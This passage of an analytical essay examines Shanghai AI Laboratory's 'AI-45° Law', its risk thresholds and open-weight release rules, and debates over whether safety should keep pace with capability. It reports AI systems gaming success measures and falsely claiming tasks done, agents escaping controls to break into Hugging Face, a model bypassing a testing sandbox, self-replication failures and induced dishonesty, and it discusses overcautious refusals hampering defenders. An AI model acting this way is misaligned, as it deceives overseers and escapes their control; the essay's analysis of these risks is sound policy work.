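How much this supports Zhou depends on what the scores measure. In the biological troubleshooting test, a more capable model gets a lower safety score by definition. Something similar probably happens in the cyber tests, where completing more attacks makes a model look less safe. So part of the decline may just be gains in capability that are also counted as losses in safety. That would still be bad news, because whatever safeguards developers added did not make up for the added capability, but it would not show that the safeguards had become worse.

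Refusal rates are a cleaner test, because a model with extensive knowledge can still refuse to share it. Among the models with the most hazardous biological knowledge, some Claude versions refused more than 90% of dangerous requests, while several Qwen models refused less than 40%. The laboratory concluded that knowledge and refusal may be independent. It was harsher about chemistry, writing that safety "has largely failed to keep pace with capability development". Qwen2.5-72B refused only 1.3% of one set of openly harmful chemistry questions.

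Concordia AI's separate monitoring programme found a similar split between developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest recorded risk index rose over a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. But the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. This suggests that safety lags partly because of developers' choices, not as an inevitable result of building stronger models.

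The 2025 figures quickly became outdated. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Version 1.5

The laboratory published its own update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), on 15 February 2026. It covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. It updated five of the seven areas but left out biological and chemical risks, even though most models might already have been in the yellow zone there.

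The new reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier ones, continuing the trend from July. Training on data that was just 1–5% misleading made models dishonest in unrelated subjects. There were also dangerous failures in the self-replication tests. For uncontrolled AI research, Liu and colleagues studied agents that change as they work by storing memories and building their own tools. These agents could pick up unsafe shortcuts or reuse unsafe tools, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection.

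Version 1.5 also tests remedies. The best result was in persuasion, where a new training method cut opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36% without reducing general ability. This is the kind of progress the law calls for, but it may not solve the problem found in the July experiment. The new persuasion tests used language models on both sides, and Liu and colleagues describe the training as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities". That suggests it makes a model harder to persuade, which would do little to protect people from a persuasive model.

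Other remedies had mixed results. Repeatedly setting an attacking model against a defending one helped repair more software vulnerabilities. Reducing the share of misleading training data improved honesty only slightly.

The zones are much less prominent in this version. In July 2025, the laboratory's summary table gave a zone for each experiment except those on collusion. Liu and colleagues' version of the table omits that column, and their abstract and introduction do not place any model in a zone. The laboratory's website lists F1.5 as the current version. Its web report, *Safety Report — F1.5*, uses different scales, grading severity from "Low" to "Critical" and marking results "Pass" or "Monitor". The report labels its benchmark data as illustrative, so its scores are not evidence about any model. Without zones, it is harder for a developer to tell which results call for controlled deployment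 and which call for a halt.

### Fixed thresholds and the 45° line

The laboratory describes its July 2025 evaluation as "guided by" the law, and Liu and colleagues use the same phrase. Concordia AI goes a little further and counts the framework among several projects that put the law into practice. The framework and the law are connected, since the coloured lines come from the 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues and the test results are plotted with capability on one axis and safety on the other. But the laboratory places the yellow lines for biology and chemistry at fixed heights on the safety axis, regardless of a model's capability.

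A fixed threshold and a required ratio of safety to capability can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs a safety score of at least 55. A model that scores 90 for capability and 60 for safety passes, although it is 30 points below the 45° line. One that scores 30 for capability and 40 for safety fails, although it is above the line. The threshold also applies to each risk separately, so refusing chemistry questions can't offset a model's skill at cyberattacks, as it could under a single overall ratio.

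Fixed thresholds are more common. They are typical of the safety policies published by the twelve developers, including Anthropic, listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They also don't require a common scale for safety and capability. The laboratory's capability scores would be a poor basis for a ratio, because the laboratory rescales each benchmark so that the weakest model tested gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. Adding a stronger model to the group would lower the other models' scores and move them closer to the 45° line or further above it, even though those models hadn't changed.

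There is one odd exception, which looks accidental. Let *K* be a model's average accuracy on the two tests of hazardous biological knowledge, and *R* its average refusal rate on the two sets of dangerous requests. The safety score is then

*S* = (1 − *K* + *R*) / 2

and requiring *S* to be at least 0.55 is the same as requiring

*R* ≥ *K* + 0.10.

On a chart of refusal against hazardous knowledge, this is a 45° line, ten points above the diagonal. Each extra point of knowledge requires an extra point of refusal. But the laboratory explains the 55% using expert scores and minimum refusal rates, not the law. The angle also depends on how many tests of each kind go into the average. The chemistry score combines three knowledge tests with two refusal tests, so its line is at about 56°.

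Under the biological line, a model that scores above 90% on the knowledge tests also cannot reach the green zone, because it would have to refuse more than 100% of dangerous requests. In July 2025, o4-mini already scored 89%. Keeping a model above 90% in the yellow zone permanently could be justified, because users may find ways around its refusals, and anyone who can download a model can try to train it to stop refusing. But its developer could then follow the law by improving safeguards as the model became more capable, and the model would still stay in the yellow zone.

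## How far has the idea spread, and what do others make of it?

The AI-45° Law has not spread far under its own name. The laboratory's risk framework has spread somewhat further, and the general idea that safety should keep up with capability is common in China and abroad. Only use of the name is direct evidence of the law's influence, because a developer can adopt the framework's thresholds without the 45° line, and Chinese officials talked about balance long before Zhou's speech.

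### Who uses the name

Most people who invoke the law work at or with Shanghai AI Laboratory. *SafeWork-R1* has the law's name in its subtitle, and Sun and colleagues build on it. The laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team used it in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Zhou's university web page credits the 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues with proposing the law. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the laboratory's framework, also names the law.

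Xinhua Silk Road, MERICS and Logogram have described the law as outside observers. There is no clear case of a Chinese regulator, an AI company or an independent research group adopting it by name as a rule for its own work. One may exist, since Chinese ministries and companies publish a great deal, much of it hard to search.

Direct criticism is just as scarce. The Logogram essay comes closest, but its objections concern the Causal Ladder rather than the 45° line. Critics may agree with the law, but it seems more likely that they find it too general to dispute, since it has no units and no deadline.

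### Who uses the framework

The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, built on it with a companion framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but does not mention the AI-45° Law.

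Tse and colleagues keep the three zones and tie them to release. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model in full. In the yellow zone it should release in stages or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers, and in the red zone it should suspend release. Thresholds need to be lower than for closed models, because a developer cannot recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

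Open-weight models are a problem for the 45° line because their users can remove the safeguards. If someone does this to a model that was on the line at release, its capability stays the same but its safety collapses, so it drops straight down on the chart. An open-weight model's position therefore depends on who is using it. Tse and colleagues say that one of the most durable defences is to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. That could appear on the chart as more safety or as less capability, depending on whether knowledge of dangerous pathogens counts as a capability.

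Tse and colleagues set their thresholds by weighing the same three factors that the laboratory analyses (environment, threat source and capability) against "societal resilience", which includes cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses a threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another. Like the law, this approach compares danger with protection, but much of the protection it counts is outside the model, which the law's safety axis does not cover.

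The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), also from November, makes lighter use of the framework. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to it, so a widely accepted Chinese principle might well have appeared there. Its chapters on AI risks and their governance cite version 2.0 in a footnote as an example of academic work, but do not name the law. They rank responses by how urgent a risk is and how bad its consequences could be, and do not use the coloured zones.

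Outside analysts have mostly praised the framework for its attention to catastrophes. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues see it as a move beyond content moderation, which is still the main concern of Chinese regulation. A national standard from April 2025, for instance, lists 31 categories of risk in areas such as content safety, discrimination and commercial fairness. These analysts also like the framework's direct link between measuring a model's abilities and planning for an emergency. Their description of the framework does not include the AI-45° Law.

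### An older formula

Chinese leaders have long spoken of *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, "coordinating development and security". Xi Jinping called this a major principle of government in his report to the Communist Party congress of October 2017. China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect eleven months before Zhou's speech, commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. In a July 2026 interview, Zhou praised the formula as a strategy that China's top leadership has kept to with rare consistency, according to 范 and 江 (2026) in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* ("Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory: China shows a major power's responsibility in global AI governance").

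The law fits China's official policy of balancing development and security, but the policy is broader. It covers the whole country's growth and the threats to it, and its term for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Zhou applied a similar idea to AI alone and added the axes, the slope and the criticism that AI is below the line. A Chinese official's call to balance development and security is therefore not evidence that the official has the law in mind.

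Chinese policies that came after Zhou's speech were not necessarily influenced by it. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a framework published under China's internet regulator in September 2024 included a scenario in which AI replicates itself and competes with humans for control. A 2025 update added the principle of "preventing loss of control", and in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". The 2024 framework appeared two months after the speech, but the Beijing statement on red lines had already covered self-replication and power-seeking in March 2024. Xi's requirement also differs from the law's call for balance, because it applies in full to every system, however capable.

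### Zhou's mountain

In the same interview, Zhou said he now prefers to compare pursuing development and safety to climbing a mountain, rather than to the tug of war people used to see. Climbers must make sure their footing is safe with every step up, he said, and can neither ignore the danger in order to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety.

The warning in both directions already appeared in 2024, but the demand about every step is new and stricter. Zhou's speech allowed short-term swings, whereas a climber can't make up for a loose foothold now with a firm one later. The image also changes what counts as too much safety. In 2024 it meant spending a long time above the line, but on a mountain no foothold is too firm, and a climber is too cautious only if they stop climbing. Taken literally, the image gives safety more priority than the diagonal does, because it makes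 safety a condition of each advance.

It is probably unwise to take the remark that literally. Zhou was speaking to journalists, and 范 and 江 do not report that he connected it with the law or revised anything. Nor did he explain how a developer should test a foothold. He also likened AI's longer-term risks to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small and may turn on people when it grows up. That comparison suggests such testing would be hard, because nobody can check how a cub will behave as an adult the way a climber checks a hold before putting weight on it.

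### Keeping pace or staying ahead

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks alignment and safety techniques must always stay ahead of capability, because humans could otherwise lose control of the future. 张 (2026) quotes him in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how do humans keep hold of the steering wheel?"), an article from September 2026. Altman accepts that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are costly, but thinks control over the pace is worth it. In the same article, OpenAI itself takes a milder position, closer to Zhou's, that alignment research has to keep up. Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, also told 张 that safety must advance in step with capability.

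The best reason for wanting safety to lead capability is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability rises by 5 points a month and a safeguard takes four months to build. A developer who starts work on safeguards for today's model will finish when capability is 20 points higher. For safety to match capability when the safeguards are ready, the developer has to aim 20 points ahead, or 40 if progress doubles in speed. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors, could speed up progress in this way. Ma's research on such systems suggests that the delay could grow as well. He found that they sometimes changed the measure of success instead of doing the task, then reported the task as done, and people noticed only when they went back to check.

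A defender of the law could reply that Altman doesn't specify how far ahead safety should be, so a lead of one point would satisfy his wording without protecting anyone. The defender could also account for the delay by counting only safeguards that would hold against the next model when measuring safety. And as long as AI is below the 45° line, Altman and Zhou are both asking for more safety work. They would disagree only once safety had caught up and Altman wanted to keep a long lead.

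### Waiting at thresholds

Others want fixed points that developers may not pass without safeguards in place. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require every frontier developer to have such a policy, similar to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

Some positions on the most advanced systems come close to calling for a halt. The World Internet Conference report urges caution in research that could lead to superintelligence until adequate safety and controllability have been established. According to 张, OpenAI said on 22 September that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless this can be done safely.

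The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake is permanent. Letting safety fall briefly behind capability is tolerable if the developer can recover, but a developer can't withdraw unsafe weights once it has published them. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is one example of waiting. According to Tse and colleagues, the company was worried that people could use the model for harm as well as good, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

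The law's defenders can accept all of this, since the laboratory sets thresholds too. Their best argument is that a threshold shows a developer when to stop but very little about what to do beforehand. A company that neglects safety until it reaches a red line will face a long wait while it builds safeguards, and strong commercial pressure to cut that wait short. Following the 45° line would mean building the safeguards as capability grows. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. These points are sound, but they limit the law to guiding investment between thresholds, while the thresholds determine whether a model goes ahead.

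Thresholds need someone to enforce them, and the World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation and deployment control in only five of the 24 countries it assessed. But a regulator would find the AI-45° Law even harder to enforce, because it requires long-run balance rather than a stop at a stated score.

### The costs of caution

Ma, who wants safety to advance in step with capability, also warned against restrictions so heavy that they hold the technology back. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("China's AI legislation: from preventing risks to seeking fit"), a June 2026 commentary in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, makes a fuller case, arguing that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat AI as a single thing, although systems differ in their abilities, stage of development and setting. Lawmakers who work from a list of feared risks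 may then write rules that do not fit what the technology can do. The commentary also calls for balance, but it means a match between a system's *neng* (roughly, its ability to do things), its *zhi* (roughly, its intelligence) and the task, rather than a balance between capability and safety.

A security incident in July 2026 gives a concrete example of the cost. OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. Restrictions on those models had got in the way of the defenders. (Looser control has its own dangers. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government testing sandbox.)

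Defenders of the law can largely agree here, since Zhou warned against excess safety from the start. They can add that the American models had poor safeguards rather than too many, because a good safeguard would distinguish an investigator from an intruder. In practice this is hard, because both may ask the same question about the same malicious code. The reply is also awkward for the law, because if needless refusals lower a model's safety score, overcaution can't lift a model above the 45° line. Zhou's warning about staying above the line too long would then apply mainly to developers who spend too much on safety research.
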